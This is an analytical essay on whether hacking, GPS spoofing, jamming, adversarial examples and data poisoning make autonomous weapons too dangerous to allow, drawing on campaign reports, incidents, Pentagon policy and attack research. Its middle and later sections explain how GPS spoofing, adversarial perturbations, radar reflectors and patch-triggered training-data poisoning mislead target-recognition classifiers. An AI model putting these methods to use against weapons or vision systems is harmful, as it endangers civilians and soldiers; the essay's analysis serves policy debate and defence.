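# Do hacking, spoofing and adversarial inputs make autonomous weapons too dangerous to allow?

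## The weapons, the attacks and the argument for a ban

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Its software compares readings from a camera, radar or heat sensor with a stored description of a target, and the weapon fires when the two match. People still design the weapon and decide where to send it, but nobody approves individual strikes. Campaigners and many governments want a treaty that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict the rest. One reason some campaigners give is that an enemy could corrupt the signals, software or image recognition the weapons depend on, disabling them or turning them on the wrong people.

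The Phalanx is a gun that the US Navy mounts on ships to shoot down incoming missiles. Its radar tracks an approaching object, and in automatic mode its computer opens fire if the object's speed and course fit the profile of a threat. Human Rights Watch, in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), lists the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome among systems that have had some autonomy for years, within limits on the type of target, the area and the time of operation. It adds loitering munitions, one-way attack drones that stay in the air searching for a target before they strike.

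With a remotely operated weapon, a person at a distance chooses the target through a communications link. The crew of an American Reaper drone, for example, works on the ground, often on another continent, watching video from the aircraft and deciding when to release a missile. Much of the flying can be automatic, but the Reaper still counts as remotely operated because a person picks the target.

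What a "ban" would cover depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon, and definitions vary. *Making the Case* (Human Rights Watch, 2016) used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean machines that would select and fire on targets without meaningful human control. It treated missile defence as a job for automatic systems, which, in the roboticist Noel Sharkey's phrase, carry out "a pre-programmed sequence of operations" in a more structured setting. By that definition, fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist in 2016, although the Phalanx has met the broader definition above for more than forty years. People who disagree about how dangerous autonomous weapons are may have different machines in mind.

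### Five kinds of attack

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition against enemy tanks. The munition flies to a search area by GPS and films the ground. It runs each frame through an image classifier trained on thousands of photographs of vehicles, and dives when the classifier labels something a tank. The enemy can interfere at several points.

Jamming drowns out a radio or navigation signal so that the receiver cannot use it. If the signal from the navigation satellites is jammed, the munition can no longer get its position from GPS and must navigate some other way or abandon the flight. Spoofing feeds a receiver or sensor a false signal that it accepts as genuine. If the satellite signal is spoofed, the munition computes a position that is wrong by some kilometres and searches the wrong place, possibly a town. Its instruments read normally throughout, whereas a jammed receiver at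 least detects the loss of signal.

Hacking is gaining unauthorised access to a weapon's software, data or supply chain to disable, alter or control the weapon. An intruder who gained access to the munition's code before launch could redraw the boundary of its search area or add a hidden command that shuts it down.

The other two attacks target the classifier. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. A pattern on a tank's turret might cause the classifier to label the tank a truck. The reverse error, classifying a bus as a tank, is more alarming. The attacker changes only the scene in front of the munition's camera, exploiting a weakness the model already has. Data poisoning creates the weakness in advance. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model later fails in a way the attacker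 chose. For example, someone might add photographs of tanks that carry a certain mark and label them "truck". The trained model could then pass its ordinary tests and still miss every tank with that mark.

The categories overlap in practice (a hacker may break into a database to poison it), but distinguishing them helps to separate an objection to autonomy from an objection to modern weapons in general. The Reaper can also be jammed, spoofed and hacked, and jamming may impair it more than it would an autonomous weapon, because the Reaper's crew cannot attack anything without the link. Adversarial examples and data poisoning most threaten weapons whose software recognises targets with no person to check the result. A security objection specific to autonomous weapons should therefore draw much of its support from these two kinds of attack.

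### What the campaigners argue

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 civil society organisations that campaigns for a treaty, raises the security objection in *Military and killer robots*, a web page addressed largely to soldiers and veterans. The page says that autonomous weapons depend on wireless communications, which enemies can hack, jam or spoof, leaving a system inoperable or its programming corrupt. As evidence, it cites a 2012 test in which researchers used a fake GPS signal to redirect an unmanned aircraft. It predicts that more sophisticated hacking could allow an enemy to take over an autonomous system completely and perhaps release its weapons. Later it says without qualification, of weapons that target people and lack meaningful human control, that "any such system that is deployed is vulnerable to hacking, or malfunction".

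The 2012 test supports much less than this. It involved only satellite navigation on one aircraft, and giving an aircraft a false position is very different from controlling the release of a weapon. The campaign also doesn't mention adversarial examples or data poisoning on this page, although they are more relevant to the weapons it opposes than anything it does mention.

The emphasis on wireless links is also awkward, because supporters of autonomous weapons see not needing them as one of the weapons' main advantages. Stop Killer Robots itself reports their argument that the weapons could operate where communications are insecure. Human Rights Watch replied in 2016 that a weapon out of contact after launch could make poor decisions about using force, with no human able to override them. The two points are stronger together, because keeping the link gives the enemy something to attack, while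 removing it leaves no one able to call the weapon off.

Stop Killer Robots also makes an argument that does not depend on attacks being common. When an autonomous weapon kills friendly troops or too many civilians, it argues, investigators will find it difficult to tell whether the error came from the weapon itself or from an enemy's tampering. The campaign argues that this widens the "accountability gap", the worry that nobody (programmer, manufacturer or commander) could be held responsible for what the weapon did. Each of them could blame tampering even if nobody had shown that it happened.

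Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the campaign, gives hacking very little weight. It called for a pre-emptive ban on two main grounds in the release that announced its report *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012). The weapons would lack the human qualities that check the killing of civilians, and the obstacles to holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Its 2016 report answers sixteen contentions by critics of a ban, none of them about hacking or spoofing. They cover compliance with the law, accountability, morality, emotion, military advantage and the merits of a treaty.

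Two passages in the 2016 report come close to describing an enemy attack on the weapons, but neither does. One is about an accident, in which a single malfunction could trigger a massive military action and a response in kind if the weapons operated in swarms. The other is about abusive owners, such as repressive governments or armed groups, who might acquire the weapons and "alter or override any programming" meant to regulate their behaviour. Human Rights Watch is also very concerned about unpredictability, but it attributes this to causes that don't require an enemy, namely software that goes on learning and programs so large that their parts may interact in ways nobody has tested.

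By 2025 Human Rights Watch had organised its case around six human-rights obligations and principles: the right to life, peaceful assembly, dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. It acknowledges in passing that the weapons also pose "security" threats, but none of the six objections, as it summarises them, depends on enemy interference. It calls many of its concerns "intrinsic and immutable", which may explain why it chose these objections. Vulnerability to attack varies between weapons and engineers can reduce it, so an organisation that wants a permanent prohibition has good reason to rely on objections that better engineering cannot remove. The case from dignity and accountability would survive if the security objection failed, but it does not support that objection, which needs its own evidence.

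The proposed prohibition has also changed shape. In 2016 Human Rights Watch asked for an absolute ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Remote-controlled armed drones and unarmed robots fell outside it. The treaty that Human Rights Watch described in 2025 would cover every weapon that selects and engages targets from sensor data, and would prohibit only some of them: those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and those that target people. "Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' term for real human command over when, where and how force is used, against whom, and with what effects. Weapons outside the prohibitions would have to meet conditions, which could include:

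- operators who understand how the system works;
- predictable and reliable technology, with a way for the operator to intervene;
- limits on the area and duration of use and on the types of target.

Stop Killer Robots likewise does not seek to ban weapons under meaningful human control, military AI in general, or robots for bomb disposal. A ship's missile defence would presumably stay in service under such a treaty, subject to conditions.

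The campaigners' scheme would let states keep weapons that meet certain conditions. One of these is reliability, which naturally includes resistance to hacking and spoofing. The scheme would therefore leave in service some weapons that an enemy can jam or hack, and would manage the risk by regulation. So under this scheme, vulnerability alone cannot be the reason for banning a weapon.

### The argument in four premises

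Getting from "enemies can tamper with these weapons" to "states should prohibit them" takes several steps. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Enemies can make autonomous weapons fail, or strike the wrong target, by jamming, spoofing, hacking, adversarial examples or data poisoning.
2. Defences cannot bring this risk down to an acceptable level.
3. Autonomy makes a successful attack worse than an attack on a weapon under human control.
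4. A risk of this kind calls for prohibition, not security requirements.

The first question is factual, and incidents and experiments can answer much of it. The answer alone does little to justify a ban, since enemies can also jam or hack ships, aircraft and guided missiles, and nobody proposes to ban those for that reason.

The second premise depends on hardening, which covers the design, testing and security measures that make attacks harder or limit their effect. It also depends on what counts as "acceptable". Part of that standard comes from international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The standard also depends on who bears the burden of proof. Human Rights Watch made an argument about this in 2016 that also applies to security. It invoked the precautionary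 principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. When defenders of the weapons point out that nobody has proved a technical solution impossible, Human Rights Watch replies that nobody has proved one would work. Anyone who accepts this argument needs only serious doubt about the defences to grant the premise. But the principle asks for cost-effective measures, and Human Rights Watch counts only the costs of negotiating and implementing a treaty. A navy that expected a ban to take away a useful defence would also count that loss.

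The argument depends on its third premise, that an attack on an autonomous weapon is worse than an attack on a remotely operated one. Otherwise the argument would also apply to the Reaper, which is more than the campaigners want. An attack on an autonomous weapon might be worse because there is no person to notice that a target looks wrong and hold fire, or because every copy of a system shares the same flaw, so one attack could make them all fail together. Yet Stop Killer Robots also doubts that human supervisors could keep up with the speed of such weapons and the volume of data. It uses this doubt to argue that oversight is a poor substitute for control, but the doubt also makes a supervised weapon look less safe, which reduces the difference the third premise relies on.

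Human Rights Watch argues that a complete ban is easier to enforce than regulation and attaches a stronger stigma to violations. Its example is cluster munitions, whose defenders used to say that armies could lawfully fire them at an isolated military target in a desert. Armies then used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. It also cites blinding lasers, which states banned in 1995 before anyone had begun to deploy them. Most of this argument concerns armies that break limits on use rather than enemies who break into weapons. It comes closest to the security problem when it warns that states in an arms race would have an incentive to field substandard weapons with untested features. If that is right, security requirements would be among the first things to suffer, but this is a forecast about how states behave, and others may reasonably doubt it.

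### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. When the treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate ‘Killer Robots’ by 2028*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot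 hold a machine accountable’*, relays diplomats' accounts that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted, and reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, with a group of government experts to report in 2028, but left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

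## Jamming, spoofing and hacking of real weapons

Five well-known episodes offer less support than one might expect for the first premise, that enemies can make autonomous weapons fail or strike the wrong target. Three involved aircraft that were unarmed or flown by a person, one probably never happened, and the only one that killed anyone did not involve an attacker.

### From the Predator to the Patriot

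In December 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Shia militants in Iraq had been watching live video from American Predators, which are armed, remotely operated drones. They used SkyGrabber, a $26 program for capturing other people's satellite downloads, which worked because the Air Force was sending the video unencrypted. The interception is well established, because American troops found recordings on captured laptops. It was eavesdropping, and US officials said they had no evidence that anyone had taken control of an aircraft. The Pentagon had reportedly known about the gap since the Bosnian campaign of the 1990s and had assumed that local adversaries wouldn't know how to exploit it. The case matters for the second premise, that defences cannot bring the risk down far enough, because encryption was a standard defence and the Air Force hadn't used it.

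In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone. An unnamed Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications, which switched it to autopilot, and had then spoofed its GPS so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base. American officials admitted losing the drone but blamed a malfunction. No independent evidence shows how Iran got it. Military GPS receivers can use an encrypted signal that is very hard to counterfeit, so if the engineer's account is true, the drone's receiver had probably fallen back on the civilian signal. In that case, losing the communications link made the drone fly automatically, using a signal that an enemy could fake.

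Six months later, in the test that Stop Killer Robots cites, researchers at the University of Texas showed that this kind of spoofing is at least physically possible. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a signal that arrives one microsecond late makes its satellite appear 300 metres further away. The spoofer receives the real satellite signals and transmits copies that line up with those reaching the aircraft. It raises the power of the copies until the receiver tracks them instead of the originals, then gradually shifts their timing, so that the calculated position moves away from the true one without a sudden jump that might raise an alarm.

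In the field test, at White Sands in New Mexico in June 2012, the team put its transmitter roughly 600 metres from a small, hovering unmanned helicopter. The false signals made the helicopter appear to be climbing, so its autopilot descended to compensate. The result is solid, but the researchers claimed only "rudimentary control". The helicopter relied on the unencrypted civilian signal and had no target-selection software to subvert.

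The alleged hack of a German missile battery would, if real, be closer to what campaigners fear. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. It can wait for its crew to approve each shot or, in automatic mode, fire on its own, which makes it an autonomous weapon by the definition used here. In July 2015 *Behörden Spiegel*, a German trade magazine, reported that hackers had got into German Patriots stationed in Turkey and that the system had carried out "unexplained" orders. The German defence ministry said it had no evidence of this and considered it extremely unlikely. The story deserves very little weight, because the magazine did not say what the orders were and no one has since corroborated its report.

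On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar), partly because the criteria for that category were too broad. The aircraft's identification transponder was probably not working. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide and approved the launch, so the system was not acting as an autonomous weapon at that moment. On 2 April, Patriots mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

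The deaths in both cases show that wrong data can lead this kind of weapon to kill the wrong people, even with a trained crew at the console. They are not evidence of hacking, because no enemy had tampered with anything. An enemy who could plant a false missile track on a Patriot's screen might get the same result, but nobody has shown that this has ever happened.

### What jamming did in Ukraine

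Russia's war on Ukraine has provided extensive evidence of enemy interference, which the older incidents lack. The typical small attack drone there is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a remotely operated quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot steers it using goggles that show the view from its camera. A jammer near the target transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. As the drone flies away from its pilot and towards the jammer, the pilot's signal weakens and the noise grows, so the link often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the pilot needs it most.

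Watling and Reynolds (2023), in *Meatgrinder*, a Royal United Services Institute study, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month and named Russian electronic warfare as a major cause. In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), they estimated that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill. Jamming was only one of the reasons. A weapon that fails most of the time can still be well worth using, since they also credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed.

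Jamming also affected weapons without a radio link. Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS to coordinates its crew has entered, hit about 70 percent of its targets when Ukraine first used it. Daniel Patt, a defence analyst, told the US Congress in 2024 that the rate fell to 6 percent within six weeks as Russian forces adapted their jamming. The shell has no pilot and selects no targets, so neither remote operation nor autonomy in the sense used here explains its weakness. The rapid decline also suggests that thorough testing before a weapon enters service may not show how well it will work once an enemy adapts.

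Both armies responded by moving more of the guidance onto the drone itself. A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with a stored map, or by adding up its own accelerations, although small errors then accumulate. For the final approach, the pilot can mark a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the image after the link fails. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that such guidance raises the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. One or two drones can then do work that used to take eight or nine. These numbers come from a fast-moving war rather than a controlled trial, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but a large gain is plausible because the link tends to fail during the final approach.

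Most of that gain doesn't require an autonomous weapon. If a pilot picks the tank and software only follows it, a person has still chosen the target. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, was a borderline case. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), operators selected the final target groups on their screens, while the drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal and prioritise targets by computer vision. Russia's V2U, a loitering munition that appeared in February 2025, seems to be an autonomous weapon. Ukrainian intelligence described it as one, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where jamming prevents radio control. That description comes from Russia's enemy, and there is no comparable figure for how often the V2U hits the right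 target.

Both armies can also defeat jamming without autonomy. Some FPV drones now trail a thin optical fibre that carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers cannot affect it. The fibre limits range, adds weight and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact. Jamming therefore makes autonomy attractive but not the only choice, and anyone who argues that autonomous targeting is a military necessity has to explain why a fibre-controlled drone could not carry out the mission in question.

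Spoofing has also sent weapons off course. Russia's Shahed drones normally fly to coordinates that their crews enter before launch, and Ukraine broadcasts false satellite signals to divert the drones. On the night of 25–26 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones, a record at the time. Ukraine's air force said it had shot down 76 and lost track of about half of the 188, probably because of electronic warfare. It said another five had flown towards Belarus. The missing drones no doubt included cheap decoys that ran out of fuel, so the number that spoofing diverted is unknown.

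When about twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Belarus said that some had strayed because of electronic interference, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. Stop Killer Robots predicts that it will be difficult to tell tampering from other causes in autonomous weapons, and this difficulty already exists for drones that don't choose targets.

### The weaknesses that remain without a link

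An autonomous weapon has no pilot's signal to jam. But it still depends on navigation and on software that could be compromised at its source, and it must recognize targets itself, where a pilot would have checked the screen. Attacks on target recognition are a newer field than jamming and have been studied in separate experiments. The weaknesses in navigation and software alone show that autonomy changes where a weapon can be attacked but does not prevent attacks.

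Vignard gives the most careful account of the remaining problems in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). She accepts that some people see jamming as an argument for more autonomy, but asks how operators would know that a weapon out of contact was working correctly and had not been compromised. A Reaper crew that loses its video knows that something is wrong, whereas the commander of a munition that sends nothing back has no such warning and may learn of a problem only from the wreckage.

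The longer a weapon stays deployed, the more time an enemy has to find and exploit a flaw in its software. Vignard cites an estimate that software flaws go uncorrected for ten months on average, and the example of Heartbleed, a bug that remained in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years. She asks whether the owner could repair such a weapon remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. Each of these would mean restoring some sort of link to the weapon. This is a minor concern for a loitering munition that flies for an hour but a much more serious one for an armed sea drone that patrols for months.

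Conventional weapons can also have a flaw that every copy shares, but Vignard argues that such a flaw could go unnoticed for longer in an autonomous weapon, because its operators are further from it in distance and time. Armies could reduce the danger by running different software on different weapons, but that would make it harder to get the weapons to work together and to test how they interact. A supplier of commercial parts, or someone who has infiltrated the supplier, can also leave a backdoor in the code. And operators who are used to machine-learning systems making surprising but successful choices lose surprise as a sign that something has gone wrong.

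The study grew out of a 2015 expert meeting and reports no attacks on autonomous weapons. Its broadest claim, that "everything that runs on software is vulnerable", applies as much to the Reaper as to any autonomous weapon. Only the points about lost contact and distant operators distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons.

### The Pentagon's rules

Militaries reply that they know all this and design for it. The fullest public version of the reply is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. It does not ban autonomous weapons. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattack and infiltration of the supply chain among the possible causes of "failure", and it requires the armed services to guard against them:

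- Designers must include anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or interference by "unauthorized parties" could cause.
- Testers must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries" who take realistic countermeasures. The tests include repeated cyber trials.
- Any AI in the weapon must withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly.
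- If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area that its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator.

The last requirement is a sensible limit on damage, but the Texas experiment shows its weakness. A weapon uses its navigation system to check whether it is inside its permitted area. If someone has spoofed that system, the weapon can leave the area while its own data show it inside. The weapon therefore needs a second, independent source of position for the rule to be much use against spoofing.

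Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. A modified weapon needs a new review if the countermeasures it is likely to face have changed enough to take it outside the earlier approval, a rule that at least takes account of what happened to Excalibur. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects under an operator's supervision are exempt from the senior review but not from the testing rules. The exemption presumably covers the Phalanx and most uses of the Patriot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need".

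One rule from 2012 dealt directly with jamming. It prohibited a semi-autonomous weapon (one that attacks only targets an operator has selected) on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 text omits this rule, but that may matter less than it seems to, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and would normally need the senior review.

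The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this is not the lowest possible level of risk, which a weapon could reach only by never attacking anything. That is a reasonable position for an army, but the second premise of the argument for a ban is that the remaining risk is unacceptable. The directive sets no numerical limit and lets the officials who want the weapon judge what is acceptable.

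Outsiders have had little chance to check that judgement. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and sparing use of waivers. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification of waivers, listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

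### What the Pentagon's own testers found

Rules for secure design have a poor record of producing secure weapons. Vignard cites Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of testing, who concluded after a review in 2014 that nearly all the weapons his office had tested were significantly vulnerable to cyberattack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that between 2012 and 2017 Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapons then under development.

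A team of two testers needed an hour to get into one weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Some programmes had installed commercial software and never changed the default password. One programme office had fixed only one of the twenty flaws found in an earlier test. When testers deliberately crashed a system, its operators were not suspicious because they were used to unexplained crashes.

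Some programme officials told the auditors that the tests were unrealistic. They had a point, because the testers sometimes started with access that an enemy would first have to gain. But the GAO thought the tests mostly understated the problem. They were short and left out some kinds of attack, so the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total. In a 2021 follow-up, the GAO found that the Pentagon had improved its testing and guidance. Yet three of the five weapons contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them, which gave the contractors little reason to build in protection.

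The GAO's findings did not concern autonomous weapons in particular and don't measure how secure those weapons are. They do give reason to doubt that a demanding directive produces secure weapons. Many of the flaws were elementary and had known, inexpensive fixes, which suggests that defence is possible but that armies in a hurry may neglect it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, or by early September, and to review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also orders rigorous security testing and calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security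 published its article, so the requirements above come from the 2023 text.

Annual review could help, because jammers adapt in six weeks and a policy left unchanged for a decade will not keep up. But pressure for speed could also weaken the testing that the whole reply depends on. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for unmanned weapons to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the department in June to question whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents, hoping that an allied government would then restrict American forces' use of its bases or airspace.

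## Fooling target recognition, and attempts to prevent it

An autonomous weapon depends on its software to recognise targets, with no pilot to check the screen. Researchers have been fooling this kind of software for more than a decade. They disagree about whether engineers can prevent this, and almost none of the evidence comes from real weapons.

### Why small changes can fool a classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough to show the problem in full. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a fixed weight, adds the results into a score, and labels the image "tank" if the score is above zero. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02. An attacker who knows the weights brightens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises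 the score by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together raise it by 2. A bus that scored −1 now scores +1, and the classifier labels it a tank. Reversing every change would hide a tank in the same way.

Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out. Their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. That square root is 100 here, so the score typically moves by about 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02. The deliberate change is a hundred times as effective. A person would notice neither change, because a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital photograph. A classifier can therefore pass any number of tests with noisy images and still fail against an attacker.

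Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are not linear. But Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) that they respond to small changes in their input enough like linear classifiers to be fooled in the same way. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues added in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that models learn faint patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to a person. If that is right, the patterns that make a model vulnerable also help make it accurate, so engineers can't simply patch the weakness like a coding error.

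### From digital images to physical objects

An enemy who can change only the scene in front of the camera needs an alteration that keeps working as the distance, angle and light vary. Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues showed this was possible in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier of everyday objects labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2. The researchers had full access to the classifier, which an enemy would not normally have.

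More recent experiments are closer to military use but still rely heavily on scale models. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a test of patterned film on a 1:18 model car at different angles and distances. The film fooled detectors 66 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the type of detector, less often than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100 percent success, but the test used an 18-centimetre printed car in front of projected photographs, and too few images for the usual measure of accuracy. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) keeps its patterns close to real camouflage and explicitly makes no claim of "physical stealth".

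Attackers also have reason to target radar image recognition. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a picture of the ground, and works at night and through smoke. People find the pictures hard to read, so an army has more reason to rely on software and an attacker has less need to hide the tampering. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulated placing small metal reflectors on and around vehicles in a public collection of military radar images. Without reflectors, the classifier was right 99.6 percent of the time. Four reflectors in calculated positions made it misidentify 69 percent of the images it had previously got right, and eight reflectors 82 percent. The effect depended mostly on placement, since four reflectors in random positions made it misidentify only 7 percent.

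The simulated attacker did not know which direction the radar would look from. Earlier studies had assumed the attacker knew this, and with that knowledge a single reflector fooled the classifier up to 99 percent of the time. The attacker did need the classifier itself or a good substitute. Reflector positions calculated for one model fooled another 77 percent of the time, but most substitutes worked less well. The attacker also needed accurate radar specifications and had to position each reflector precisely. If a vehicle moved, its reflectors would need to be realigned. According to Lemeire and colleagues, nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system.

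Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, altered only digital files from the same collection. With full access to eight classifiers, they fooled them an average of 79 percent of the time by warping the images slightly. They also found that such classifiers tend to rely too heavily on the ground around a vehicle. This suggests that accuracy above 99 percent on these images partly reflects familiar backgrounds and would be lower elsewhere.

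These success rates are easy to misread. Most of the vehicle types in the radar collection are military, and an attack that makes a tank look like a self-propelled gun counts as a success even though a munition might be programmed to attack both. The camouflage experiments measure how well vehicles hide, so they support the first premise's claim that enemies can make autonomous weapons fail, but not its claim about striking the wrong target. The turtle comes closer to supporting that second claim, because a harmless object was labelled a weapon. But to make a munition attack a bus this way, someone would normally have to get the pattern onto the bus.

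### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning could turn a civilian vehicle into a target more directly. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoDetect* at TNO, a Dutch research institute, using 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They added a small patch to some images, changed the labels in those images to "military truck", and trained two widely used object detectors on the altered dataset. The attack counted as successful if a detector later labelled objects as military trucks when the patch was in the picture.

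| Training images poisoned | Attack success | Accuracy score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95% |
| 20% (one detector) | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86% |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77% |

The ranges cover nine patch sizes. The accuracy score is F1, which penalises both missed objects and false labels.

At the poisoning levels where the attack often worked, it also damaged the detector enough that an army would probably notice in routine testing. Much of the effect may have come from the false labels alone rather than the patch, because the detectors often mislabelled clean images as military trucks at a similar or higher rate. The researchers also added every patch digitally and never photographed a real one. The attack looks crude, but they warn that subtler methods, which already work on simpler classifiers with less poisoned data, could carry over to object detectors.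 Attackers have a realistic route into military systems because developers increasingly use open datasets and ready-trained models that are too large to inspect by hand.

The TNO team also built a filter to find poisoned images before training. Given one poisoned and one clean image of military vehicles, it rated the poisoned one more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. The filter barely worked on the smallest patches. The researchers suggested these might be too small to matter, but in their own results the smallest patch produced the 39 percent success rate at 30 percent poisoning, the highest at that level.

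### Camouflage, decoys and a cardboard box

Armies deceived human gunners long before target-recognition software existed. Nets and smoke hide vehicles from both people and software, and decoys can attract fire from either. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Deception is therefore an argument against autonomous weapons in particular only if they are easier to deceive than people, or make mistakes that people would not.

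There is some evidence that attacks on target recognition make autonomous weapons too dangerous to allow. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a DARPA trial in which eight US marines tried to reach a robot that had learned to detect people by watching them walk around. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight. A human sentry would surely have noticed the moving box. The marines fooled the robot without mathematics or access to its software, by behaving in ways that were missing from its training data.

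*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, concluded that adversarial attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Attackers need to know a lot about the system, and ordinary methods of hiding are often cheaper and more effective. This is a good reason to worry less about adversarial examples, but not to trust autonomous weapons more, because an enemy can get a cardboard box to hide in much more easily than a copy of the weapon's classifier.

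### What the defences guarantee

In adversarial training, engineers generate adversarial examples while the model is learning and train it to label them correctly. This is probably the most dependable defence in practice, but it doesn't guarantee protection, because good results show only that the model resists the attacks someone has tried.

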